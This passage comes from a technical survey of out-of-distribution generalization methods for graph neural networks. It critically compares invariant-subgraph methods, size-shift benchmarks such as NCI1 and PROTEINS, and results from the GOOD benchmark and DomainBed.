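2/|G| · (the sum of I(h_i; h_G) over misplaced base nodes − the same sum over misplaced motif nodes),

where |G| is the number of nodes. As long as the graph vector mainly describes the base, this error grows with the number of misplaced nodes.

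LIRS can completely swap the invariant and spurious parts of a graph. On the pooled two-piece data, GSAT's objective favours the base. If GSAT marks the base (the star) as invariant, biased infomax learns to describe the motif (the house), the clusters separate graphs by motif, and LIRS then treats the motif as spurious.

The check in step 2 cannot detect this mistake, because it rejects only subgraphs that the model does not use. A model that relies on the star loses confidence when the star is removed, so the drop exceeds τ and LIRS accepts the estimate.

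LIRS did not have the true subgraphs for GOOD-HIV, so it used GSAT's estimates. These were good enough to help, since replacing biased infomax with the ordinary version lowered the score on both the size and scaffold splits.

### Separating shared from unique information

*Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (December 2025) introduces RIG (redundancy-guided invariant graph learning), which splits the information that C and the spurious part S jointly give about the label into four parts: what only C provides, what only S provides, what both provide (redundant information), and what is available only from the two together (synergy).

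In Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9, the base carries 1.02 bits of information about the label, all redundant with the motif, and the motif alone provides another 0.57 bits. By the definition RIG uses, the pooled two-piece data has 0.19 bits of redundant information, 0.20 unique to the base and 0.10 synergistic. The motif has no unique information there, because a noisier copy of the base would predict the label as well as the motif does.

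Unlike CIGA's second version, RIG rewards only the redundant part of the leftover's information, and it drops CIGA's inequality. It maximizes

I(Ĝ_c; Y) + the redundant information of Ĝ_c and Ĝ_s about Y,

subject to GALA's contrastive condition. The table gives the value of this sum for three selections.

| Selected subgraph | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | Pooled two-piece data |
|---|---|---|
| whole graph | 1.58 | 0.49 |
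| motif | 2.60 | 0.38 |
| base | 2.03 | 0.58 |

Redundancy is symmetric, so its value is the same whichever of the two parts is the rationale. Only the first term distinguishes them, and it favours the more informative part, which is the base in the two-piece data. Any preference for the motif must therefore come from GALA's condition, which assumes that the shortcut dominates.

RIG also cannot compute the redundant information directly, so it maximizes a lower bound, which is the information in a quantity computable exactly from either subgraph alone. In both of these datasets every motif occurs with every base, so no such quantity is informative and the exact bound is zero. In practice, RIG only penalizes the difference between two learned vectors, one from each subgraph.

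The experiments show little improvement over GALA. With a motif strength of 0.7 and a base strength of 0.9, RIG scored 65.6% and GALA 64.4%, with standard deviations above 4 points over five runs. On graphs made from coloured digits, both scored 69%.

### Keeping the variant features

A base whose relation to the label changes can still help predict the label if its current relation is known. *Unifying invariant and variant features for graph out-of-distribution via probability of necessity* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in SNIGL, which combines a classifier that uses invariant features with one that uses variant features and is adapted to the test environment.

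The invariant classifier uses CIGA's objective and adds a reward for subgraphs that are both necessary and sufficient for the label. The reward comes from a lower bound on the probability that a subgraph c has both properties for label y:

(P(y | c) − P(y)) / (1 − P(c)).

Suppose half of all graphs have the label +1. A subgraph that occurs in exactly those graphs has a bound of 1. The bound is 0.67 if the subgraph occurs in only half of the +1 graphs and no others, or in all of the +1 graphs and half of the others. The reward therefore discourages a rationale that covers only some graphs of a class, which is the problem LIRS identifies.

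To use the variant features, SNIGL needs a set of unlabelled test graphs. The invariant classifier gives these graphs provisional labels, and a new classifier learns to predict the labels from the variant subgraphs. SNIGL then corrects for the errors in the provisional labels.

In the running example, the base is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment, so only 10% of graphs with a star have the label +1. A classifier that follows the motif is right 75% of the time and assigns +1 to 30% of them. The correction subtracts the error rate and rescales: (0.30 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.10, the true value. SNIGL can now use the star as evidence for −1. For balanced labels, it adds the logits of the two classifiers. A house on a star gets log 3 − log 9, which gives −1 a probability of 75%. The combined classifier is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the motif alone. (For unbalanced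 labels, one must also subtract the logit of the label's overall frequency. The paper adds it, which appears to be a sign error.)

The calculation requires the motif and base to be independent given the label. That holds in the two-piece data but not when the base depends on the motif. In the earlier example where the motif and base agree in 90% of graphs, the motif classifier assigns +1 to 90% of graphs with a star, and the correction gives a probability of 130% when the true value is 70%.

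On the mixed version of Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9, SNIGL scored 78.2%, GALA 70.4% and ERM 49.6%. SNIGL had an advantage because, unlike the other two, it adapts to unlabelled test graphs.

### Reweighting features instead of removing them

Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* that ordinary training often finds the invariant features but gives them too little weight. They trained a GNN with ERM on the concept-shift version of GOOD-Motif, and its test accuracy rose slowly from 35.4% to 73.0%. When they instead froze the GNN after ten epochs and refitted only its last layer, on data balanced so that the base no longer predicted the label, accuracy rose to 87.5%. The GNN's features therefore already encoded the motif, but the original last layer relied too heavily on the base. However, balancing the data requires knowing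 which group each graph belongs to.

Their own method, SCARCE, learns features without class labels. A GNN first learns to encode graphs so that a second network can reconstruct them, which encourages the GNN to keep information about both motif and base. The GNN then learns to prevent an adversary like LECI's from predicting the environment, while still allowing reconstruction. Ideally, the feature direction that separates the environments shrinks by some factor ε but isn't erased.

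The shrinking matters only if the final classifier is penalized for large weights. A linear classifier needs a weight 1/ε times as large to use the shrunken direction as much as before, so a squared penalty on that weight rises by a factor of 1/ε². With ε = 0.5, the penalty for relying on the base is four times as large. Without a penalty, the classifier can enlarge the weight and undo the shrinking.

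On the same GOOD-Motif shift, SCARCE with a GCN scored 69.6%, compared with 65.9% for the reconstruction stage alone and 53.0% for ERM. RGCL, an earlier label-free method that compares altered copies of graphs, scored 70.1%. SCARCE had the environment labels in this test. When there are none, it clusters label-free features, as LIRS does, but across the whole training set. In synthetic tests, shrinking increased the error when the same direction separated the environments and predicted the label.

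## Training on small graphs and testing on large ones

Most of the experiments so far use synthetic graphs in which the researchers know the invariant part. For real graphs, Yehudai and colleagues devised a size test that several later papers reuse. It uses four public datasets, NCI1, NCI109, PROTEINS and DD. For each dataset, a classifier trains on the smaller half of the graphs and is tested on the largest tenth. A random tenth of the training half serves as the validation set, so tuning gives no direct information about performance on large graphs.

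NCI1 and NCI109 contain molecules screened for activity against cancer. PROTEINS and DD contain proteins labeled as enzymes or non-enzymes. The figures below come from Bevilacqua and colleagues, except the class shares for medium-sized graphs, which were calculated by subtraction.

| | NCI1 | NCI109 | PROTEINS | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs in the smallest half | 2,157 | 2,079 | 567 | 592 |
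| Graphs in the largest tenth | 412 | 421 | 112 | 118 |
| Average nodes, smallest half | 20 | 20 | 15 | 144 |
| Average nodes, largest tenth | 61 | 61 | 138 | 746 |
| Class A, smallest half | 62% | 62% | 42% | 35% |
| Class A, medium-sized graphs | 41% | 41% | 75% | 83% |
| Class A, largest tenth | 19% | 21% | 90% | 80% |

### A change in class balance

In all four datasets, the class that is more common among the training graphs is less common among the test graphs. Neither of the main causal models allows this. In the graphon model, the label depends on the graphon and the size depends on the environment, so each class should make up the same share of graphs at every size. CIGA's model requires the invariant subgraph, which determines the label, to be independent of the environment.

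Suppose a functional group makes molecules more likely to belong to class B. If larger molecules contain the group more often, the probability that a molecule with the group belongs to class B can still be the same at every size. If instead 80% of class B and 20% of class A contain the group at every size, that probability changes with the share of molecules in class B. In NCI1, it would be 71% in the smallest half of the molecules and 94% in the largest tenth. Since these datasets violate their model, Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that each one may need its own account of how graphs change with size.

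The imbalance also makes accuracy misleading. On PROTEINS, a classifier that puts every large protein in class A is right 90% of the time. The papers therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Class B is the positive class, so TP counts the class B graphs labelled B, TN counts the class A graphs labelled A, FP counts the class A graphs labelled B, and FN counts the class B graphs labelled A. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. A classifier that always predicts the same class also scores 0, by convention.

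MCC still depends on the class balance. A classifier that labels 70% of each class correctly scores 0.40 when the classes are equally common, but 0.32 at the class balance of the large NCI1 graphs and 0.25 at that of the large PROTEINS graphs. MCC can therefore be lower on large graphs even if the classifier recognizes each class as well as it does on small ones.

### Densities against ordinary networks

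Bevilacqua and colleagues compared their subgraph densities with several GNNs. They gave the rarer training class more weight in the loss and kept the version of each network with the best validation MCC. For IRM, they split the training graphs at their median size, which gave IRM two real environments. The table shows the mean MCC over ten runs.

| Method | NCI1 | NCI109 | PROTEINS | DD | Average |
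|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| PNA with IRM | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| GCN | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| GCN with IRM | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| GIN | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GIN with IRM | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| RPGIN | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| One-hot densities | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
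| Densities with GIN | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Densities with RPGIN | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Kernel on densities | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Densities with GIN have the same average as PNA with IRM, 0.01 higher than plain PNA. Each average has a standard error of about 0.01 from random starting weights alone, so the averages are too close to rank the three methods.

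IRM raised PNA's average slightly and lowered GCN's and GIN's. This is better evidence about IRM than a test with random environments, but both environments come from the smaller half of the data, so they may provide little information about graphs several times larger. Replacing the sum in the readout with a mean or a maximum, which other researchers had proposed for graphs of unfamiliar sizes, lowered each GNN's average.

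### CIGA and the rows from an earlier paper

Chen and colleagues used the same split in their 2022 paper on CIGA, again with ten runs. Their IRM and V-REx baselines used random environments. IB-IRM adds an information bottleneck to IRM, and GIB uses one to select a subgraph.

| Method | NCI1 | NCI109 | PROTEINS | DD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| IRM | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
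| V-REx | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| EIIL | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| IB-IRM | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| ASAP | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| GIB | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| DIR | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CNC | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| CIGAv1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| CIGAv2 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
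| In-distribution oracle | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Chen and colleagues' table also lists the three density methods, with exactly the same means and standard deviations as in the earlier paper. Independent runs would almost never match exactly, so these rows are almost certainly copies. CIGA's lead of 0.04 over densities with GIN therefore compares networks that two groups trained differently. Bevilacqua and colleagues tuned the width and learning rate of their networks, while Chen and colleagues fixed both and tuned CIGA's penalty weights. Chen and colleagues also don't mention class weights when they describe their training.

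The baselines in the later paper seem weaker mainly because of the choice of network. On NCI1, GIN scored 0.25 in the earlier paper and ERM scored 0.15 in the later one. "ERM" here is a GCN with an averaging readout on three datasets and a GIN with a maximum readout on PROTEINS. In the earlier paper, the same combination scored 0.20, 0.15, 0.28 and 0.19, an average of 0.205. The later average is 0.20, so this baseline was about as good overall as before, although individual scores moved by up to 0.08. CIGAv1 leads it by 0.09, but leads the earlier paper's plain PNA by only 0.05. Since CIGA itself used the weaker GNN, the table does not show whether it would improve a stronger one.

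CIGAv1's lead over ERM is about five times the standard error due to random starting weights. More than half of that lead comes from PROTEINS, where the test set contains only 11 proteins of class B. A classifier that labels 81 of the 101 class A proteins correctly has an MCC of 0.24 if it also recognizes 6 of the 11 class B proteins, and 0.42 if it recognizes 9. Three proteins can therefore account for a difference as large as CIGAv1's gain on PROTEINS. Repeating the training does not reduce this uncertainty, because every run uses the same 112 test graphs.

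The oracle scores also need adjusting. Because the oracle uses shuffled data, its test graphs should have roughly the class balance of the whole dataset. If the oracle is equally accurate on both classes, the class balance of the large graphs would reduce its scores to about 0.26 and 0.31 on the two molecule datasets, where ERM scores 0.15 and 0.16, and to about 0.25 and 0.27 on the two protein datasets, where ERM scores 0.22 and 0.27. A substantial gap remains on the molecule datasets, but most or all of the apparent effect of the size shift on the protein datasets may come from the metric.

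### The Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel

The Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, which uses neither a neural network nor a causal model, has the highest score on NCI1. It starts by labelling each node with its attribute, such as the chemical element. In each round, every node gets a new label that encodes its old label and its neighbours' labels. A carbon atom's label might become "carbon bonded to a carbon and an oxygen". After three rounds, a label describes the surroundings up to three bonds away, which is also the information available to a three-layer GNN.

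The kernel then counts how often each label occurs in a graph. It measures the similarity of two graphs by multiplying their counts for each label and adding the products. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, predicts each graph's class from these similarities.

On NCI1 the kernel scored 0.39, above the oracle's 0.32. The oracle score comes from one small GNN on easier data, so it is not an upper limit for this test. The kernel may have done well because atoms form only a few bonds in molecules of any size, so many local patterns in large molecules also occur in small ones. On Bevilacqua and colleagues' random graphs, where node degrees grow with graph size, the same kernel labelled only 1% of the larger test graphs correctly after training on a single size.

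This can't be the whole explanation, because the kernel scored only 0.21 on NCI109, which has nearly the same graph sizes and class balance as NCI1. On PROTEINS and DD it scored 0.00. Bevilacqua and colleagues describe these two results as random and stress that a method should work consistently across datasets. A score of exactly zero on both suggests that the kernel put all the large graphs in one class. This could easily happen if the counts aren't normalized. The classifier adds a constant to a weighted sum of counts, and if every count grows fivefold, the constant that separated the small graphs becomes too small to matter.

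### Shrinking the training graphs

In *SizeShiftReg*, Buffelli, Liò and Vandin (2022) create a size change within the training data by making smaller copies of the training graphs, and they train a GNN to process both versions similarly. They assume that whatever determines the label does not depend on graph size, but they do not assume that a particular random process generated the graphs.

1. A coarsening algorithm divides a graph's nodes into groups and merges each group into a single node. Two merged nodes share an edge if any of their original nodes did. The features of a merged node are the sum, mean or maximum of the original ones.
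2. Each training graph gets two such copies, with 80% and 90% of its nodes. A 20-atom molecule, for example, yields graphs of 16 and 18 nodes.
3. The GNN computes node vectors for the original and for each copy. A penalty compares the two sets of vectors by their means and by their second to fifth central moments, which describe features such as spread and skew.
4. Training minimizes the classification loss on the original graphs plus 0.1 times the total penalty.

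The penalty compares distributions, so the two versions can have different numbers of nodes. But even if the distributions match perfectly, a readout that adds node vectors gives a total 25% larger for 20 nodes than for 16.

Buffelli and colleagues used the four-dataset split and kept the earlier hyperparameters, but ran every method 50 times instead of 10 because the scores varied so much. Each entry gives the MCC first without the penalty, then with it.

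| GNN | NCI1 | NCI109 | PROTEINS | DD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.22 → 0.33 | 0.23 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.27 |
| GCN | 0.17 → 0.25 | 0.15 → 0.19 | 0.21 → 0.29 | 0.24 → 0.26 | 0.19 → 0.25 |
| GIN | 0.19 → 0.23 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.25 → 0.36 | 0.23 → 0.25 | 0.21 → 0.26 |

The penalty helped in all 12 comparisons. Buffelli and colleagues describe the average gain as 21% to 30%, or about 0.05 in MCC. The largest gains are again on PROTEINS, which has 11 graphs of class B. They chose the penalty weight and the amount of shrinking with GIN on the PROTEINS validation set and used the same values everywhere, so the gains did not require tuning either setting for each dataset. The penalty also helped all three GNNs on a fifth dataset, social networks from the music service Deezer, where GCN's score rose from 0.49 to 0.59.

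The repeated runs also change the earlier ranking. Densities with GIN averaged 0.24, slightly above every plain GNN and slightly below all three GNNs with the penalty. PNA with IRM fell from 0.25 to about 0.21, below plain PNA. GIN's score on NCI1 fell from 0.25 to 0.19. Rerunning a baseline thus changed its score by as much as many of the gains these papers report for new methods.

It is unclear why such mild shrinking helps, since the test graphs are on average three to nine times as large as the training graphs. Stronger shrinking would imitate that difference better, but it often did worse. With copies half the original size, GIN scored 0.07 on NCI1, compared with 0.19 without the penalty. Buffelli and colleagues suggest that very small copies contain too little information. Merging a molecule's atoms also doesn't produce a real smaller molecule, so the penalty may work partly by reducing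 overfitting in general. A comparison with an equally strong penalty unrelated to size would help separate these explanations.

### Separating size from the label

In *Enhancing Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks through Disentangled Representation Learning*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) try to remove information about graph size from the vector used to predict the label. Their method, DISGEN, creates two altered versions of each training graph.

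1. An ordinary GNN trains on the labels. An explanation method then scores each edge by how much it affects this GNN's prediction.
2. Removing the highest-scoring edges gives a graph with the same number of nodes but, ideally, a different label.
3. Removing the lowest-scoring nodes gives a smaller graph with the same label. If the GNN's prediction changes, DISGEN removes fewer nodes and tries again.
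4. A new GNN processes all three graphs, and two small networks turn its output into a size vector and a label vector.
5. One loss pulls the original's size vector towards that of the graph with equally many nodes and away from that of the smaller graph. Another trains the label vectors of the original and the smaller graph to predict their shared label.
6. A *decoupling loss* discourages the two small networks from encoding the same information.

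At test time, DISGEN uses only the label vector. For the decoupling loss, let H_t and H_s be matrices that contain the hidden vectors for label and size, with one row per graph. DISGEN finds the matrix P that best predicts H_s from H_t and minimizes

1/D², where D = ‖H_t P − H_s‖.

A large D is supposed to mean that the label vectors contain little information about size, but multiplying H_s by 10 also multiplies D by 10 without removing any information. P captures only linear relations, so H_t could still determine size through a nonlinear one. In their theorems, Huang and colleagues conclude only that size and label are more likely to be separated as D grows.

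Huang and colleagues tested DISGEN on PROTEINS, NCI1 and two other datasets. They also trained on graphs from the smallest half and tested on the largest tenth, but held out some small graphs as a second test set. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive graphs that the classifier finds). The table gives F1 on the large graphs for three kinds of GNN, including a graph transformer (GT).

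| Method | PROTEINS, GCN | PROTEINS, GIN | PROTEINS, GT | NCI1, GCN | NCI1, GIN | NCI1, GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.7 | 74.4 | 71.6 | 38.9 | 30.9 | 41.5 |
| IRM | 74.5 | 75.1 | 71.7 | 39.9 | 30.0 | 35.7 |
| SizeShiftReg | 70.9 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 39.9 | 32.6 | 42.8 |
| CIGAv2 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 73.0 | 41.2 | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| DISGEN | 83.4 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 43.5 | 33.0 | 45.5 |

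DISGEN has the highest score in every column. Across all four datasets, it improved on ordinary training by an average of 6.6 points with GCN, 3.3 with GIN and 4.5 with the transformer. For CIGAv2, the individual scores give average gains of 3.8, 2.6 and 0.4 points, and for SizeShiftReg 1.4, 1.6 and −0.6. (The averages printed in the paper differ for some of these, but match for DISGEN.)

These scores cannot be converted to MCC. F1 depends on which class counts as positive. Putting every large protein in class A would score 95 if A is the positive class and 0 if B is. GCN's F1 on PROTEINS was slightly higher on the large graphs than on the small ones, which may only reflect the different class balance.

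The reliability of the gains is also hard to judge. DISGEN's score of 83.41 on PROTEINS has a printed standard deviation of 0.31. If that is in percentage points, it is smaller than the change one misclassified graph would usually make in a test set of about 112 graphs. If it is a fraction, the standard deviation is 31 points.

In an ablation with GCN, most of DISGEN's gain on large graphs required both the altered graphs and the decoupling loss. Average F1 was 67.8 with ordinary training and 74.4 with the full method, compared with 68.6 without the altered graphs and 69.0 without the decoupling loss.

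*Graph Representational Learning* (2025) orders the test graphs of six datasets, including PROTEINS and NCI109, by their structural distance from the training graphs. An error bound based on this distance was loose but tracked test error. This suggests that unfamiliar structure may matter more than the number of nodes itself.

In the triangle-counting test from *GraphUniverse*, GIN failed on larger graphs, but two other networks, GPS and NSD, kept their performance. Both have components that use more global information about the graph. The choice of network can thus matter a great deal, even without a method that looks for invariant features.

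## The GOOD benchmark: comparing methods with ordinary training

The scores on NCI1, PROTEINS and the other two datasets are hard to compare because each group trained its own baselines with its own networks. Gui and colleagues designed GOOD to avoid this problem. For each dataset, nearly every method uses the same GNN, and all use the same training, validation and test graphs. GOOD also separates the change in size from the loss of the correlation between base and label, two shifts that Spurious-Motif combines.

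GOOD has 11 datasets, six that require a prediction for each graph and five that require one for each node. Gui and colleagues chose one or two properties of each dataset, such as graph size or scaffold, for a total of 17. For each property, they made a covariate-shift split, a concept-shift split and an unshifted split for reference. This gives 51 splits, 34 of which contain a shift.

### Two shifts from the same property

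Gui and colleagues create a covariate shift in size by assigning different size ranges to training, validation and testing. GOOD-Motif has five ranges of base size and pairs bases with motifs at random, so size gives no information about the label. Training uses the three smallest ranges, validation the next, and testing the largest.

GOOD-HIV runs in the opposite direction. *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (Zeng and Gan, 2025) lists the average number of nodes per graph in each part of the data.

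| Size split | Training | Shifted validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-Motif, covariate shift | 16.9 | 39.2 | 87.2 |
| GOOD-HIV, covariate shift | 27.9 | 15.5 | 12.1 |
| GOOD-Motif, concept shift | 51.8 | 51.5 | 51.6 |
| GOOD-HIV, concept shift | 31.2 | 20.1 | 19.4 |

A classifier for GOOD-HIV thus trains on large molecules and is tested on small ones, the reverse of the small-to-large tests on NCI1 and PROTEINS. The theorem by Yehudai and colleagues concerns large graphs with local patterns that small graphs lack. Most local patterns in a small molecule probably also occur in larger ones, yet ERM's ROC-AUC falls by about 24 points. Small molecules may simply be harder to classify in this dataset. GOOD's results don't rule this out, because they include no score for a classifier trained and tested only on small molecules.

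To make a concept shift from real data, Gui and colleagues scan the dataset and add each graph to a group with a probability that depends on its size and label. All remaining graphs go into the last group.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 large and 1,000 small molecules, and 100 of each are active. The training set contains 80% of the large inactive molecules, 80% of the small active ones, and 20% of each of the other two groups. In the training set, 3% of large molecules and 31% of small ones are active. The remaining molecules form the test set, where these percentages are reversed.

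This procedure also changes the mix of sizes. Most molecules in the example are inactive, so 74% of the training molecules are large, compared with 26% of the test molecules. A similar side effect could explain why the average size drops from 31.2 to 19.4 in GOOD-HIV's concept-shift split. In GOOD-Motif, where Gui and colleagues could generate graphs as needed, the average size hardly changes. The correlation between size and label also disappears in the test set instead of reversing, which makes the shift milder.

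GOOD provides environment labels, so IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO can use real groups of graphs instead of random ones. But its concept-shift training environments differ very little, which gives methods that compare environments little variation to learn from. In GOOD-Motif's split by base, each motif has its usual base 99%, 97% or 95% of the time in the three training environments. Gui and colleagues kept these rates similar on purpose, because mixing very different correlations would weaken the shortcut. A classifier that predicts the motif from the base alone has error rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, with a variance of 0.00027. Even with a weight of 100, V-REx's variance penalty would be 0.027, which is less than the classifier's average error of 0.03.

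### The results from 2022

Gui and colleagues tested ten methods. They report ten runs per method in the abstract, but three to ten in the caption of the main table. Eight of the methods apply to graph-level tasks: ERM, IRM, V-REx, GroupDRO, DIR, DANN, Deep Coral and Mixup. DANN trains the network to prevent an adversary from identifying the environment, Deep Coral matches the covariances of features between environments, and Mixup trains on blends of examples.

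V-REx had the best score on 7 of the 34 shifted splits, GroupDRO on 8, and IRM and DIR on 3 each. These counts are weak evidence, because if all methods were equally good, a method that ran on every split would come first on about four by chance. The table gives a more informative direct comparison with ERM. It covers the 20 shifted splits with graph-level tasks and uses the mean scores with shifted validation data.

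| Method | Best of the eight methods | Better than ERM |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 split | not applicable |
| IRM | 2 splits | 8 splits |
| V-REx | 6 splits | 12 splits |
| GroupDRO | 4 splits | 13 splits |
| DIR | 3 splits | 3 splits |

ERM came first only once, but IRM beat it on fewer than half of the splits, and DIR lost to it on 17 of the 20 splits. Many winning margins were tiny. For example, V-REx won the concept-shift split of GOOD-Motif by base with 81.56%, compared with 81.44% for ERM. Gui and colleagues conclude that current methods can improve generalization, "but not significantly".

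Their results for the size splits are similar, apart from DIR's. GOOD-HIV scores are ROC-AUC and GOOD-Motif scores are accuracy.

| Method | GOOD-HIV, covariate | GOOD-HIV, concept | GOOD-Motif, covariate | GOOD-Motif, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9% | 63.3% | 51.7% | 70.8% |
| IRM | 59.0% | 59.9% | 51.4% | 69.8% |
| V-REx | 58.5% | 60.2% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| GroupDRO | 59.0% | 61.4% | 52.0% | 70.0% |
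| DANN | 58.7% | 65.3% | 51.5% | 70.7% |
| Deep Coral | 60.1% | 62.3% | 51.0% | 70.5% |
| Mixup | 59.0% | 64.9% | 51.5% | 67.8% |
| DIR | 57.1% | 72.6% | 50.4% | 56.3% |

On GOOD-HIV, DIR has the highest score under concept shift, 9 points above ERM, and the lowest under covariate shift. On the unshifted split, ERM scores 80.9% and DIR 79.4%. In the concept-shift version, where molecule size helps predict activity in training, ERM's score on new molecules like the training ones rises to 88.1%, while DIR's is 79.2%. DIR therefore seems to make little use of size, which lowers its score under the training conditions but helps when the correlation reverses.

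Covariate shift involves no such reversal to protect against, and recombining parts of training graphs does not give DIR new size ranges to learn from.

DIR's advantage under concept shift does not extend to GOOD-Motif, where it trails ERM by 14 points. DIR was already behind on the unshifted split, with 73.5% accuracy compared with ERM's 92.1%.

Zeng and Gan's new scores for the concept-shift splits show the same pattern. On GOOD-HIV by size, DIR scored 69.7% and CIGA 73.2%, compared with 52.2% for ERM. On GOOD-Motif by size, ERM scored 65.6%, compared with 47.1% for DIR and 52.0% for CIGA. But FLAG, which adds small adversarial changes to node features and does not look for an invariant subgraph, also scored 73.2% on GOOD-HIV. So a method can reduce the harm from the size shortcut without identifying what makes a molecule active.

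### Choosing a model without the test data

A network changes throughout training, so researchers must choose which saved version to use. Gui and colleagues report two scores for each method, one from the version that did best on ordinary validation graphs, which resemble the training graphs, and one from the version that did best on shifted validation graphs. Choosing one version over the other can reverse the ranking of two methods.

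| Split | Method | Ordinary validation | Shifted validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-HIV by size, covariate | ERM | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| | V-REx | 60.2% | 58.5% |
| GOOD-Motif by size, covariate | ERM | 51.3% | 51.7% |
| | V-REx | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| GOOD-SST2 by sentence length, concept | ERM | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| | IRM | 66.6% | 77.5% |

GOOD-SST2 contains sentences represented as graphs of words. IRM's 5-point lead on it exists only with shifted validation data.

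Choosing a model on shifted validation data usually helps, but not always. On GOOD-Motif with unfamiliar bases, the validation graphs are built on stars and the test graphs on paths. Choosing the ERM model by its accuracy on the star graphs lowered its test accuracy from 70.0% to 68.7%.

The choice of validation data can affect scores more than the choice of method. On the concept-shift split of GOOD-HIV by size, using shifted rather than ordinary validation data raised ERM's score by 18.5 points and cut DIR's lead over ERM from 24 points to 9. How much DIR helps therefore depends on whether a practitioner has labelled molecules from a third source, where size and activity are related differently than in the training data.

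The alternatives to ERM also have settings to tune, such as a penalty weight or DIR's selection fraction. For each method, Gui and colleagues tried three to eight values and kept the one with the best validation score. They fixed the learning rate, dropout and number of layers for each dataset, so ERM had essentially one configuration. This should have given the alternatives a small advantage, which makes their failure to clearly outperform ERM more convincing.

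Research on images had already raised the same concern. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for unfamiliar environments is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. Both had also co-written the paper that introduced IRM. They compare three ways:

1. Hold out some data from every training environment, and choose the model with the best score on the combined held-out data. This assumes that the test data will be similar.
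2. Leave out one training environment at a time, train on the others and measure accuracy on the missing one. Choose the settings with the best average, then retrain on all the environments. This treats the test environment as another draw from the same population of environments.
3. Choose by accuracy on data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark, because a practitioner would not have these data. To limit the advantage, they allow only 20 queries per method and do not allow a choice among saved versions.

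GOOD's shifted validation set is closest to the second approach, but it uses one fixed environment and allows a choice among saved versions. For Spurious-Motif, Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used validation sets without a spurious correlation, which are closer to the third approach.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a benchmark with seven image datasets and nine methods, including ERM, IRM and GroupDRO. They tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method and test environment. They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. They conclude that carefully implemented ERM matches or beats the best methods on all the datasets.

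DomainBed's ERM also beat the best previously published average on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the earlier method. Part of this gain probably comes from a larger network, since DomainBed used 50 layers and most earlier work on PACS used 18. The comparison within DomainBed is therefore a fairer test of the methods than the comparison with older papers, which shows how much a good baseline matters.

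As recently as 2025, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) stated that no current method had shown a significant improvement over ERM in experiments. The paper cites DomainBed for this claim and does not retest it. Its own benchmark is about predicting a trained model's accuracy on shifted data and contains no graphs.

### Scores since 2022

In their 2025 paper on LIRS, Yao and colleagues compare ERM with 18 other methods on GOOD's covariate-shift splits. The table lists some of these methods, then gives counts for all 18.

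| Method | GOOD-HIV, size | GOOD-HIV, scaffold | GOOD-Motif, size | GOOD-Motif, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.94% | 69.58% | 51.74% | 68.66% |
| IRM | 59.00% | 67.97% | 51.41% | 70.65% |
| V-REx | 58.53% | 70.77% | 52.67% | 71.47% |
| DIR | 58.08% | 68.07% | 52.27% | 62.07% |
| GSAT | 58.06% | 68.66% | 53.20% | 62.80% |
| DisC | 58.76% | 68.07% | 50.39% | 51.08% |
| CIGA | 59.55% | 69.40% | 49.14% | 66.43% |
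| GREA | 60.71% | 67.79% | 54.13% | 56.74% |
| EQuAD | 64.19% | 72.24% | 59.72% | 67.11% |
| LIRS | 66.64% | 72.82% | 74.95% | 75.51% |
| Methods above ERM | 7 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
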